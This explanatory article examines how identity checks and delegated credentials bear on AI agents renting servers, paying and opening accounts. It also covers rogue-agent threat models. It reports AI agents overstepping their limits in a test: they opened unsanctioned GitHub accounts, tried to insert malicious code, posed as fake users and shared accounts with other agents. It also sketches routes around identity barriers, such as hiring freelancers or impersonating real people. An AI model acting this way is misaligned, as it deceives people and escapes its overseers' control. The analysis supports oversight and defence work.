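# What identity checks still block when AI agents act through a person's verified accounts

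## Identity checks, verified accounts and agents that borrow them

An identity check is a procedure that ties an account to a real, legally recognised person or company. Banks call it "know your customer" (KYC) and are legally required to do it. Cloud and phone companies run their own checks, which range from thorough to almost nonexistent. An AI agent, a program that uses an AI model to carry out tasks on websites and in other software, has no legal identity and no date of birth, passport or taxpayer number to enter on a form. An agent working alone struggles to get past this identity barrier. But many agents use accounts that a person opened and verified months or years earlier, and it is much less clear what the checks still stop in that case.

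### Renting a server, with and without help

Renting a server, a computer in somebody else's data center that customers pay for by the hour, is an ordinary example. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, publishes the sign-up steps for new customers. The applicant gives an email address and a password, enters contact details, accepts the customer agreement, adds a valid payment method and confirms a billing address. Then the applicant gives a phone number and types in the code that AWS sends to it. There may also be a CAPTCHA, a small puzzle that websites use to keep bots out. The payment method is required. In the guide to its European Sovereign Cloud, a separate service, AWS tells applicants that they cannot continue without one.

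An agent with no accounts can fill in the name and address on AWS's sign-up form. It gets stuck at the payment card, because cards normally come from banks, and banks want to know who their customers are. It may get stuck at the phone number for a similar reason. Most of the difficulty therefore comes from the companies that issue cards and phone numbers, rather than from AWS's form.

The difficulty mostly disappears when the same agent can use its owner's accounts. If the owner already rents servers from AWS, the agent signs in with a stored key and starts a machine without signing up for anything, and AWS charges the owner's card. If the owner has never used AWS, the agent can fill in the form with the owner's card and phone number, then find the code in the owner's messages or ask the owner to read it out. Every entry on the form is true, and the account is in the name of a real person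 who can pay the bill.

An agent without access to an owner's accounts could instead offer an online freelancer a fee to open a cloud account and hand over the login. The freelancer would sign up with their own card and phone number, so AWS would again have a real person's name, though that person may not know what the server is for. The agent would still need a way to pay the freelancer, but this could be easier than paying AWS directly, since a freelancer might accept cryptocurrency, or even a promise of payment, from a client who never shows a passport.

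Starting the machine, installing software and running it are the same in every version, but the card and the phone number come from different places. When the agent works alone, it has nobody to supply them. In the version with an owner, the owner supplied them before the task began, and in the version with a freelancer, the freelancer supplies them halfway through.

### Who is opening this account, is this the same user, may this action go ahead?

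A company that runs accounts has to find out who is opening an account, whether the user logging in is the same one as before, and whether a particular action may go ahead. These are separate questions, and an identity check covers only the first. They are easy to confuse because a human customer who signs up and buys something can encounter all three within ten minutes.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes identity proofing from authentication in its guidelines on digital identity. NIST's *Glossary* uses "identity proofing" for collecting and verifying information about someone to establish assurance in the identity they claim. Authentication is narrower. The user "proves possession and control of one or more authenticators", such as a password or a security key, that belong to an existing account, and the service infers that the user is the account's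 known holder. That inference holds as long as people keep their passwords and keys to themselves, and it fails when someone deliberately gives a password to an agent. A fingerprint or face scan ties the login more closely to a person's body, but the session that follows still rests on a secret that the user's browser or app presents to the service, and an agent working inside that browser can use that session.

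A "subject" in these guidelines is a natural person, and the glossary specifies that a natural person is not "synthetic or artificial". NIST's *Introduction* to the guidelines lists several matters they do not explicitly address, including access to application programming interfaces (the channels through which one program uses another) on a person's behalf. Much of what agents do fits that description. A service that follows the guidelines closely can therefore have a very good idea of who its customer is but no settled way to tell the customer from the customer's software.

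Authorization, the permission to carry out a particular action, is separate from identity. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with an agent that books a flight. The user could paste a card number into the agent's instructions and tell it to stay within a budget, but then only the agent's reliability would prevent overspending. Or the user could let the agent buy through a booking service that stores the card and enforces a spending limit. An identity check would give the same result in both cases, because the card and its owner are the same.

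They also imagine a doctor whose agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with the doctor's ordinary credentials. The portal treats the agent as the doctor and gives it access to every patient record, including a video assessment that this text-only agent cannot process. The agent writes a diagnosis without it and adds a stock caveat that nobody notices, so the doctor risks making a bad treatment decision. The mechanism is ordinary. The portal matched a valid login to the right account but misidentified who was reading the records. For agents, impersonation means using the login of a principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts, so that the service treats the agent as the principal.

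US consumer law also treats authorization as separate from identity. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs*, a transfer is not unauthorized if the consumer gave the means of access to the person who made it, unless the consumer has told the bank that this person's transfers are no longer authorized. If a fraudster tricks a consumer into revealing a login, the consumer has not given access in this sense and is still protected. The guidance is about persons, and it is unsettled how far it applies to software that a consumer has let into an account. If it does apply, giving an agent a banking login looks more like lending a friend a debit card and PIN than like having them stolen.

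### Bank accounts

The bank's identity check is the most heavily regulated of the checks between an agent and a rented server. eCFR's *Customer identification program requirements for banks*, a section of the online US federal regulations, sets the minimum for the United States. Before opening an account, a bank must obtain the customer's name, address and identification number, and an individual's date of birth. For a US person the number is a taxpayer number. A foreign customer can instead give the number of a passport or another government document that shows nationality or residence and carries a photograph or similar safeguard. The bank must then verify enough of this information to form "a reasonable belief that it knows the true identity of each customer". It can inspect a driver's license or passport. It can also verify identity without documents, for example by comparing the customer's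 answers with a credit agency's records, and it can open accounts for people who never appear in person.

The bank has to collect the information before it opens the account, but it may verify it within a reasonable time afterward, and it must set terms for how the customer may use the account in the meantime. A customer with a convincing false identity might therefore get some use of the account before the bank closes it. When the customer is a company, the bank can rely on papers such as articles of incorporation. Under this rule it has to check the individuals who control the account only when it cannot verify the company by the usual methods. This is of limited help to an agent, since somebody has to form the company.

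All of these duties apply when someone opens an account. The *Interagency Interpretive Guidance on Customer Identification Program Requirements*, which FinCEN (the Treasury's financial crime unit) and the banking regulators issued in 2004 and 2005, generally defines a "customer" as "a person that opens a new account". If someone with power of attorney opens an account for a competent adult, the adult is the customer and the person with the power is "merely an agent". Someone who joins an existing account as co-owner is also a customer, because they start a new relationship with the bank. An existing account holder who renews a loan or takes out another one does not become a new customer, provided the bank reasonably believes it knows who they are.

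Although nobody wrote those answers with AI in mind, and a power of attorney presupposes a human being or a company to hold it, the reasoning applies fairly directly to AI agents. An agent that logs in to its owner's account does not open a new one, so the identification rule does not require the bank to check anyone's identity. Because an existing customer can open another account at the same bank without being identified again, an agent could presumably apply for one in its owner's name and face only whatever extra checks the bank has chosen to add. The regulators did warn that identifying customers does not satisfy a bank's other duties, such as reporting suspicious activity. Those duties continue for as long as the account is in use.

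### Cloud accounts

AWS's published sign-up steps include no general request for an identity document, although customers in India may face additional verification. AWS asks for a working card and a reachable phone. In effect, it relies on checks made by other companies, because the bank that issued the card knows its customer and the phone company may know the subscriber. This is a reasonable way to ensure that bills get paid. More generally, NIST's guidelines allow a service to offer anonymous or pseudonymous accounts if it doesn't need confidence in a user's real-life identity. But relying on the card makes the identity barrier at a cloud company largely the bank's, and anyone who supplies a valid card gets past most of it.

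In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would require cloud computing companies to run customer identification programs for their foreign customers, much as banks do. The department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), announced it in *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (2024). AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a copy from March 2025.

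A different kind of rule took effect on 19 November 2026, when the United States began to control remote access to advanced AI chips. BIS (2026) said the aim was to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions. Before then, US export controls did not stop a foreign data center from renting out chips to customers in countries where shipping the same chips would need a license. BIS had concluded in 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud fell outside its export regulations, and reaffirmed that view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

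According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's analysis, the new control requires a license from anyone who exports or transfers the covered chips knowing that they will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to certain companies. These companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed, at one data center or across several linked ones, which is roughly the power of 750 Nvidia H100 chips. Data centers that were already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a license.

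The rule's central requirement is an export license, which does not depend on whether a person or an agent operates the account. The rule also gives data center operators a reason to find out where their large corporate customers are headquartered, and Morrison Foerster advises operators to review their customer due diligence. But the rule does not impose a general identity check on people who rent servers. For someone renting one ordinary machine in the United States, the cloud company still seems to decide what identity checks to make.

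### Phone numbers

Rules for phone numbers vary widely between countries. Germany's Telecommunications Act requires providers to record a prepaid customer's name, address and date of birth and check them against an identity document before activating the SIM card. India also requires phone companies to verify their subscribers. The United Kingdom and the United States have long left companies largely free to decide whether to identify prepaid customers, so a shopper could pay cash for a SIM card and give no name.

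A code sent to a phone shows that whoever is signing up can read messages sent to that number. The number can also be traced to a verified person only if it comes from a country where phone companies must identify subscribers, and even then the cloud company learns the number but not the subscriber's name. How hard this check is to pass for an agent with no accounts depends on which countries' numbers the service accepts. The check hardly hinders an agent that can read its owner's messages.

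### Three threat models and a thesis

Whether these checks limit the harm AI agents could do depends on the threat model, meaning who or what is behind the harm and which steps it has to complete. An autonomous rogue agent pursues goals that no person has given it, and no person knowingly helps it. It might want a server to run a copy of itself beyond its developer's control. In misuse, a person deliberately uses an agent to cause harm, such as a fraudster who has an agent rent servers for fake banking sites. In a human-assisted pathway to harm, a person performs steps that the agent cannot, knowingly or not, as the freelancer did by opening the cloud account.

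The categories overlap. A rogue agent that deceives a freelancer is using a human-assisted pathway even though nobody is knowingly helping it, and a fraudster's agent may also need hired help.

The thesis to test is that identity checks mainly stop autonomous rogue agents, and among those, mainly agents that have neither someone else's accounts nor anyone to complete the sign-up for them. The server example makes this seem almost obvious, because a person who misuses an agent can supply an identity, and so can a hired helper.

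Identity checks may still deter misuse even if an agent can pass them by using a person's verified account. Fraudsters do not like to rent servers in their own names, so a check that is easy to pass may still force them to choose between being traceable and paying for a stolen identity. Banks and merchants could also begin to check the agent itself each time it uses an account, an approach known as "know your agent". A borrowed account would then no longer be enough.

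An agent that goes rogue in the middle of a job is the most awkward case for the thesis. It counts as an autonomous rogue agent because nobody gave it its new goal, yet it still holds every login its owner lent it. How the barrier affects such an agent depends on its starting credentials, the accounts and permissions it holds when the scenario begins. Two evaluators could reach opposite conclusions about the same model if one starts the test with a logged-in cloud account and the other starts it with no credentials.

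## How a person's accounts are handed to an agent

To let an agent use an existing account, a person must give it a delegated credential, which can be a password, a browser that is already signed in, or a narrower permission made for the purpose. These credentials differ in how much the agent can do, whether the service can detect the agent, and how easily the person can withdraw access. The account holder usually does one of four things: shares a login, approves a token that names both user and agent, signs a permission to pay, or opens an account for the agent to operate. In each case, a person or company, not the agent, has passed the identity check.

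### Sharing a login

The simplest arrangement is impersonation. The person types a password into the agent's chat window, saves it where the agent can retrieve it, or signs in to a website and lets the agent control the browser. An agent in a signed-in browser never needs the password, because the browser sends its session cookie, a small file that marks it as logged in, with each click, whether a person or a program makes it.

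An agent using a person's account looks like that person to the service. The logs may contain oddities, such as a login from a data center or a form filled in faster than anyone can type, but nothing in the request identifies the agent. It is nearly impossible to tell such an agent's actions from the user's, according to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for online logins. An agent that works through the website also bypasses the permission controls that companies build into their programming interfaces.

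Once a person hands an account to an agent, the agent can do almost anything the account holder can. A bank might still ask for a fingerprint before it pays a new recipient, which an agent can't supply, although it may get past a texted code. The account holder may have told the agent only to check a balance, but the bank has no record of that instruction and can't enforce it.

Access is hard to take back cleanly. The principal has to change the password and end the open sessions, because on some services a session stays open after a password change. Ending the sessions usually signs the principal out everywhere too, since the service doesn't list the agent's access as a separate entry that the principal could cancel. If the agent has set up a mail-forwarding rule or created a second access key, that may keep working after the password changes.

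Businesses do much the same with API keys, which are in effect long passwords for programs. According to figures cited in *AI Identity*, a survey of the field by Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys and only 21.9% treat agents as having their own identities. If five agents share a key, the log shows the key but not which agent used it, and cancelling the key stops all five.

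Some products keep the password in a vault, so the agent can use it without reading it. This is safer because nobody can trick an agent into revealing a password it has never seen. But the service still receives a valid login, and once logged in, the agent has the same access as if it had read the password.

### A token that names both user and agent

OAuth, the standard behind many "connect your calendar" buttons, lets a user give software access to an account without sharing the password. The agent sends the user to the calendar company's login page, where the user logs in and sees a list of the requested permissions, such as reading events. If the user agrees, the company issues a token, a piece of data that the agent attaches to each later request.

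Even so, according to South's white paper, services often log an agent's request in the same way as one that the user made directly. An on-behalf-of token avoids this by putting the user and the agent in separate fields. An invented example might contain:

```
{
  "sub": "customer-4821",
  "act": { "sub": "booking-agent-07" },
  "scope": "calendar.read",
  "exp": 1796482800
}
```

The outer "sub" (subject) field identifies the user whose calendar it is, and the "act" (actor) field identifies the agent using it. The "scope" field lists the permitted actions, and "exp" gives the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970, here 3 pm UTC on 5 December 2026. The issuer signs the whole token, so if the agent changed "calendar.read" to "calendar.write", the signature would no longer match and the calendar service would reject the request.

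The service can therefore identify both parties and enforce the limit itself. An agent with this token can't delete a meeting, even if a malicious web page causes it to try. Scopes can be broader than they look, though. An agent with permission only to read a mailbox can read the login codes and password-reset links that arrive there, which may let it into accounts the user never meant to connect.

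The user withdraws access by removing the agent from the service's list of connected apps. The user's own password and devices keep working. However, services that check only a token's signature and expiry time will accept a cancelled token until it expires, so issuers often keep tokens short-lived.

Revoking an agent's access gets harder when the agent passes part of its authority to helper agents. Some token formats let an agent make a more restricted copy without contacting the issuer, so the issuer may not know which copies exist. Revocation in such systems is "largely unsolved", according to South's white paper. Letting each credential work only a fixed number of times is a partial remedy, because it limits the damage if the revocation arrives late.

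### Three facts a service could verify

Earlier in 2025, Tobin South, the white paper's lead editor, and other researchers had set out a fuller version of this idea, which they call authenticated delegation. It is meant to let any website, company or other agent verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent is acting for a specific human user, and that the user has permitted the actions the agent is trying to take.

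The user first logs in to an OpenID provider, a company such as Google that confirms its users' logins to other sites. The provider issues the user an ID token, the same kind it already issues for those logins. The user then registers the agent, which gets its own ID token. The agent's token might hold only a unique number, or it might also document what the agent can and cannot do.

Finally, the user signs a delegation token. It contains references to the other two tokens, so nobody can attach it to a different user or agent. It can also list the agent's permissions, when they expire, and where a service can check whether the user has revoked them. A service that trusts the provider verifies all of this before it lets the agent in. In the telemedicine example, the portal could have learned that the doctor's agent couldn't process video and asked a human to review the recording.

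Writing the permissions is the harder problem. People find it easiest to set limits in ordinary language, but a phrase like "private emails" means different things in different contexts. South and colleagues therefore recommend precise limits on resources, such as folders and databases, which ordinary software can enforce. A user might tell an agent to work on the files for one project and stay out of the financial folders. A language model would turn this into a formal access policy for the user to check and approve. The software would then keep the agent out of the financial folders even if someone later tricked the agent.

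The paper describes several drawbacks. Users may miss errors in the translated policy, and an attacker might manipulate the model into writing a broader one. Users may have to authorize the agent separately at each service. The OpenID provider could also track which services each agent visits and so learn a lot about the agent's user.

How firmly the scheme ties an agent to a real person matters most for the identity barrier. South and colleagues allow the link to run through an email account, a stronger form of digital identity, or an account within an organisation. Authenticated delegation adds no identity check of its own and relies on whatever check the principal has already been through. A delegation that rests on a bank's identity check leads back to someone a court could find, but one that rests on a free email account may lead back only to an email address.

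Delegation tokens also work only if services require them. An agent that holds both a token and the person's password can ignore the token and log in with the password if the website accepts either.

### Permission to pay for one purchase

A payment permission is usually much narrower than access to an account. The agent gets authority to make one purchase or spend up to a limit, but not to browse the account the money comes from. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) records this authority in signed documents called mandates. South's white paper describes how the protocol worked in October 2025.

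Suppose a user asks an agent for a return ticket to Leeds on Friday for no more than £60, and signs this instruction as an Intent Mandate. The agent finds a ticket for £52. The user can approve it by signing a Cart Mandate for that purchase. The user can also authorize the agent in advance to generate the Cart Mandate itself, which it does only if the ticket exactly meets the conditions of the Intent Mandate. Either way, the signed mandates are evidence of what the user asked for and what the agent agreed to buy.

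OpenAI and the payments company Stripe published a different protocol, the Agentic Commerce Protocol, in September 2025 to standardise the checkout. The agent sends the merchant an order and a payment token, which Stripe can restrict to one merchant, a maximum amount and a time period. The merchant can decline the order, or accept it and charge the token.

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, from October 2025, starts earlier, when an agent arrives at a merchant's website. The agent signs its requests with a cryptographic key that the merchant can look up, which helps the merchant tell an approved shopping agent from a bot copying its prices. A shop could in principle use all three protocols, since AP2 mainly proves what the user wanted, the OpenAI and Stripe protocol completes the order, and Visa's identifies the agent.

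Shops that have adopted none of them can still accept a one-purchase permission if it takes the form of a card. Link, Stripe's digital wallet, can create a virtual card that works only for the approved purchase, according to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026). The agent never receives the underlying card number. The shop receives a card payment and may not know that an agent made it.

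Spending limits catch overcharges but can miss other mistakes, such as GeekRadar's example of shoes ordered in the wrong size at the expected price. Limits can also fail when several agents spend from one budget. If two agents both check a £500 budget before either has paid, each may treat a £400 purchase as within the limit.

*Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the software vendor ChainIT, proposes that the payment system set the money aside before it issues a credential, so only £100 would be left for the second agent. Each credential works once, for one exact transaction, and is no longer valid if the payee or the amount changes after a person has approved the payment. ChainIT is describing its own product, but the budget problem is real and an identity check would not prevent it.

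A permission for a single purchase ends when the agent uses it or when it expires. The principal can cancel it before then if the payment company offers a way to. Once the agent has paid, a principal who wants a refund is in the same position as any other customer.

### An account for the agent

A verified owner can also set up an account for the agent to operate. Cloud companies have offered something like this for years. The owner of an AWS account can create a separate identity for a program, restrict it to starting small machines in one region, and delete it at any time. AWS doesn't ask for another payment card or phone number, because the owner is still the customer and gets the bill.

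Payment companies are starting to do the same with money. In September 2026 Ant International, the global payments arm of China's Ant Group, introduced Account for Agent. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts* (2026) describes it as a business account that an AI agent can hold and use to move money under set permissions. The account includes real-time monitoring and a check on the agent's identity, and the business can step in. Ant also promises to cover all losses when a malicious prompt tricks an agent or the agent misreads an instruction.

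Ant's product is a business account, so a business still backs it, although the headline suggests that the identity barrier is gone. An agent that "holds" one is probably more like an employee with a company card than a new customer of the bank. The product would not help an agent that no business backs.

The arrangement makes the agent's activity easier to follow because its payments appear under its own account instead of among the finance department's. The owner can also freeze that account without disturbing the others. But the owner may have little chance to approve payments in advance. PYMNTS reports that agents can pay each other as little as $0.000001 through Ant's payment protocol, and no one will approve payments that small one at a time. The business has to rely on the limits it set beforehand and on noticing when something goes wrong.

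### What "know your agent" adds

A bank's KYC file doesn't show who an agent is, whom it belongs to or who authorized it. Gordon (2026) reports in *'Know your agent'* that Zhuoqun Bian, president of Ant Digital Technologies, summed up "know your agent" in those three questions at a conference in September 2026.

With the answers, a bank could treat a customer and the customer's agent differently even though they use the same account. It might carry out a large transfer when the customer requests it, but hold the same transfer when an unfamiliar agent does. A shop could block a faulty agent and still serve its owner. Neither measure is practical when agents impersonate their owners.

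How much a check establishes depends on the scheme. Web Bot Auth, a proposed internet standard, adds a cryptographic signature to an agent's web requests. According to South's white paper, the signature authenticates the agent platform to the website. A shop would learn which company runs the agent, but would need other evidence of who the agent is acting for and what that person has permitted.

The white paper also describes KYAPay, a protocol for agents that need to use a service where no account exists yet. It combines verified identity claims and payment information in one token, which the agent can use to sign up and pay in a single step. A shared password only gets an agent into existing accounts, whereas a KYAPay token could let it open new ones at services that accept it. Someone with a legal identity presumably still has to vouch for the claims, but may not need to repeat the identity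 check for each new account.

There is no common system yet. Vouched sells an identity check for software, modelled on KYC, and HUMAN Security sells a tool that helps websites tell authorized agents from malicious bots. Otsuka and colleagues found that products in this market use incompatible credential formats and disagree about which issuers to trust. According to Gordon, Ant International announced on 6 September 2026 that it had begun working with Visa and Mastercard on a way for card networks, digital wallets and marketplaces to recognise trusted agents across their systems.

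Even a common system would mostly establish where an agent came from. Otsuka and colleagues argue that a credential can verify what an agent is but cannot guarantee what it will do, since the same model can produce different outputs from the same input. Blackburn and colleagues similarly argue that a signature can be valid while the agent acts outside its purpose. A credential also does not require a bank to admit outside agents, and it does not settle who pays when one makes a mistake. Credentials are mainly useful because they let a service limit a particular agent and trace what it did.

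### Muse and other consumer agents

Meta's Muse, a personal agent that launched in the United States in September 2026, combines several of these arrangements. It had passed 11 million users in the US and Canada by 9 November (Ingham, 2026, *Meta to launch Muse AI assistant in UK within weeks*) and reached the UK later that month. SiliconANGLE lists email, calendar, financial, health and smart home apps among the services Muse needs to connect to.

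Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes an agent that runs on a separate virtual machine for each user, a walled-off computer in the cloud with its own browser. Users can connect services or type passwords into the browser, and Muse can use the stored credentials without seeing them. At launch, Meta also planned to support the password manager 1Password so that Muse could use people's existing logins. For payment, Link creates a one-time-use card.

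What a shop sees therefore varies by retailer. GeekRadar reports that at some of Meta's UK partners, customers can connect an account so that Muse can retrieve a booking or reorder something. At others, Muse navigates the retailer's website. If it logs in there with a stored password, it is impersonating the customer, even though Meta has protected the password well. Muse could then pay on the same shopping trip with a card that works for only one purchase.

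Meta uses a second agent, the Sentinel, to control Muse. The two run separately on the same virtual machine, and Meta says nothing Muse does reaches the internet without the Sentinel's approval. When Muse suggests an action, the Sentinel allows it, blocks it or sends it to the user, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Users can restrict a permission to a particular task, service, transaction or period. They can let Muse read email but not send it.

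Muse prompts the user for approval before sensitive actions such as sending an email or making a purchase. GeekRadar reports that in the UK, each purchase needs separate approval even if the user has connected the shop and saved a payment method. Users can watch the browser, take it over or stop the task, and they can disconnect a service at any time.

A broad permission can still cover more than the user had in mind. Permission to answer messages, for example, can let an agent give out the user's home address. In late September a seller in Toronto found that Muse had arranged for a buyer to collect a keyboard from his building without his knowledge. He blamed a standing permission to answer messages on Facebook Marketplace, according to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026). *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI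 agents* (Sood, 2026) reported at the time that Meta was investigating and that it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions.

Asking users for approval more often would not necessarily help. Meta executives told Axios that people who have to approve every small action may start to do so reflexively, so Muse lets lower-risk tasks go ahead once the user has authorized them. Techlicious reports that users approved 93% of the permission prompts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. That is some evidence for the concern, but many of those requests may have been reasonable, so the figure doesn't show how many people approved requests without reading them.

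OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, which launched in July 2025, also uses a browser in the cloud. When a website requires a login, the user takes control and types the password. OpenAI said the model does not see what the user enters. The agent then continues in the signed-in session. At launch, OpenAI had trained it to ask before actions with real consequences, such as purchases, and to refuse bank transfers. The user had to watch some sensitive tasks, including sending email.

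Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome, which began as a pilot in August 2025, works in the user's own browser, where the user may already be signed in to dozens of sites. The user could grant or withdraw access site by site, and Claude asked before publishing anything, making a purchase or sharing personal data. During the pilot, Anthropic blocked Claude from financial websites altogether.

When any of these agents works in a signed-in browser, its maker decides which actions need confirmation. The bank or shop that runs the account may not know about these rules. If the Sentinel wrongly allows an action, the website receives a valid request from a signed-in customer and will probably carry it out. An on-behalf-of token or a payment permission gives the service or the payment company a limit it can enforce itself.

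| Arrangement | Who passed the identity check | What the service sees | What the agent can do | How the principal withdraws access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared login or signed-in browser | The account holder | The account holder | Almost anything the account holder can do | Change the password and end all sessions |
| On-behalf-of token | The account holder, if the service checks identity at all | The user and the agent, in separate fields | Only the actions in the token's scope | Disconnect the agent; some tokens work until they expire |
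| Signed payment permission | The holder of the card or account that pays | A payment, with signed proof of the user's instructions under AP2 | Make one purchase or spend up to a limit | Cancel it before the agent pays; afterwards, seek a refund |
| Account for the agent | The owner, such as a business | The agent's own activity, under a verified owner | Whatever the owner's limits allow | Freeze or close the agent's account |

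## The view that identity checks still stop an AI with nobody behind it

Shared logins, tokens, payment permissions and agent accounts all need an owner who has already passed an identity check. An agent without an owner still has no card to enter on the AWS sign-up form. The case for identity checks is strongest against an autonomous rogue agent that starts with no credentials and has nobody helping it.

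Suppose a copy of a model is running on a machine its developer doesn't control and tries to keep itself running. It has to find another server before someone switches the machine off, and then keep paying for that server. On this view, it will fail, or at least stay small, because it can't open the kind of account that server companies expect customers to pay from.

### A record that skill does not create

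Many online obstacles test what a program can do. CAPTCHAs, for example, have become much less effective at keeping bots out as models have improved. But a legal identity consists of entries in official records. When a bank looks up a taxpayer number, an agent can't create a missing entry by filling in the form more skilfully.

Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, traces people's legal personhood to birth certificates, social security numbers and national identification systems. Agents have none of these, and Xu calls the identification requirements of banks and card networks "insurmountable" for them. Xu therefore argues for a blockchain economy where agents would not need banks. But someone who wants to keep rogue agents out of the economy can accept the same premise. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security when agents buy and sell, similarly notes that know-your-customer and anti-money-laundering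 rules assume human account holders.

"Insurmountable" is too strong, though. A US bank needs only a reasonable belief that it knows who its customer is. An agent can't create a record of its own, but it could try to pass as someone who has one, and its chances would depend on how skilled it was. Criminals were opening accounts in other people's names long before AI, and banks still don't catch all of them.

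The argument from registries is therefore strongest against an agent that is honest about what it is, and a rogue agent has little reason to be honest. Lying is still risky for the agent, because the person whose identity it uses may notice the account and the bank may close it. The agent would then have to find another identity.

### Staying online costs money

Unlike a small program, which can sit unnoticed on an old computer for years, a large AI model needs expensive chips for as long as it runs, so an agent with nobody behind it needs an income. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines how an agent might get one. The paper calls an agent "self-sovereign" if it pays for its own operation and can carry on without its creator.

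They describe four levels of independence. At the first, a human sponsor provides the accounts, the computing power and the means of payment, and can stop the agent by withdrawing them. An agent reaches the second level when it controls its own money and its expected revenue covers its costs:

```
E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry
```

E[R] is the agent's expected revenue over a period such as a week. The costs, in order, are running the model, outside tools, servers and storage, transaction fees, and work wasted on failed attempts.

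An agent at this level can have a lot of money and still be easy to stop. It depends on a particular host or what Qu and colleagues call an "identity-gated account", and whoever controls that host or account can shut the agent down. To reach the third level, the agent has to start new copies elsewhere faster than people remove them. At the fourth, it can also adapt its own code and strategy to changing conditions.

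At the third level, identity checks affect both how fast the agent can open accounts and how fast companies can close them. The checks slow the agent down if it needs a new identity for each account. If it instead runs many copies under one name, a cloud company that discovers one copy can shut them all down. An agent that can open four accounts a week while companies close five will eventually run out of accounts, even if it is good at everything else.

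There is little evidence on whether agents can earn enough to cover their running costs. Qu and colleagues cite an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. They also cite the developer MiniMax, which says running an agent on one of its models costs about $1 an hour, or $168 a week. At that rate, the blogging agent would roughly break even. But MiniMax's figure applies only to certain configurations, and the blog income came through a platform, which presumably paid it into somebody's account.

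According to the same paper, an advanced agent completed only 2.5% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, a test based on real freelance work. That result dates from 2025, and models have improved a great deal since, so it would be unwise to rely on agents staying too incompetent to earn a living. The stronger argument is that employers, advertisers and freelance platforms generally want to know whom they are paying, so an agent may face identity checks when it collects money as well as when it spends it.

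### What the replication tests measured

The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has the most direct evidence on whether models can do the practical work. The institute's self-replication benchmark, RepliBench, has 20 tasks covering skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet. They include passing know-your-customer checks for financial services and buying computing power from a cloud company.

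The published trend covers 11 of the 20 tasks. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models had passed 60%. Models did best at the early stages, obtaining money and computing power, and struggled more with copying themselves onto the new machines and keeping access to them.

The 60% is an average over 11 tasks, not a pass rate for identity checks. It seems to count against the view because identity checks should stop an AI from obtaining money and computing power, but the UK AI Security Institute doesn't give a separate score for the know-your-customer task or say whether it was one of the 11.

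The tasks are also simplified versions of the real actions, since evaluators have good reason not to let a model try false identities on a real bank. A simulated check can show that a model understands what the bank requires and can produce something that looks right, but not whether the result would match a real taxpayer's records or whether the bank would still accept it after unusual activity on the account.

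Completing all the steps in a row is also harder than completing each one separately. If an agent had a 60% chance at each of four independent stages, it would complete all four about 13% of the time. This is only an illustration, because real stages are not independent and an agent might be able to retry. The UK AI Security Institute adds that the agent would have to remain undetected throughout. It judged at the time that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and it had seen no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. In a summary, *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute noted that even a perfect score would not necessarily mean that a model could replicate in the real world.

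The results show that the clerical part of signing up is a poor defence. Models can increasingly find a provider, follow its instructions and complete a purchase. The defence therefore depends more on requirements an agent can't meet through competence, as it should according to the argument from registries. The tests didn't measure how well those requirements stop an agent.

As of late November 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's blog listed no update on the self-replication tasks, although the institute had published many other evaluations that year. Models have become much more capable since summer 2025, so the old scores probably understate what current models can do.

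*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) tests self-replication, which it defines as an agent deploying a complete working copy of itself on other machines without human supervision. In one scenario, agents have to keep a service running while an automated process periodically shuts down parts of it. The experiment tests how an agent behaves under threat of termination. It never requires the agent to obtain money or open an account, so a model could do very well on it and still be unable to rent a server.

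### Invented people on GitHub

In July 2026, agents opened accounts on the real internet without anyone telling them to, during a routine test of cybersecurity skills described in the UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026). The institute ran the test 122 times across seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

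In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, to which anyone can propose changes. The agent created an account on GitHub, which hosted the project, and proposed the change. It then created a second account and posed as another human user to endorse the proposal, according to the institute's technical report as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). A human maintainer recognised the code as malicious and rejected it. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

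GitHub lets users propose changes without giving their legal names. It does try to block automated sign-ups, but the agent got past that check, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. Bot detection tests how a user behaves, so a skilled enough agent can pass it, as it can a CAPTCHA. The incident is good evidence that an agent can get accounts of this kind and use them to pose as people who don't exist.

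Accounts can also pass from one agent to another. In the same incident, the institute found that one agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others working on the challenge, with instructions for reusing accounts it had created. Later agents found and used those accounts. So an agent that can't sign up for a service may still get an account from another agent, with no person involved.

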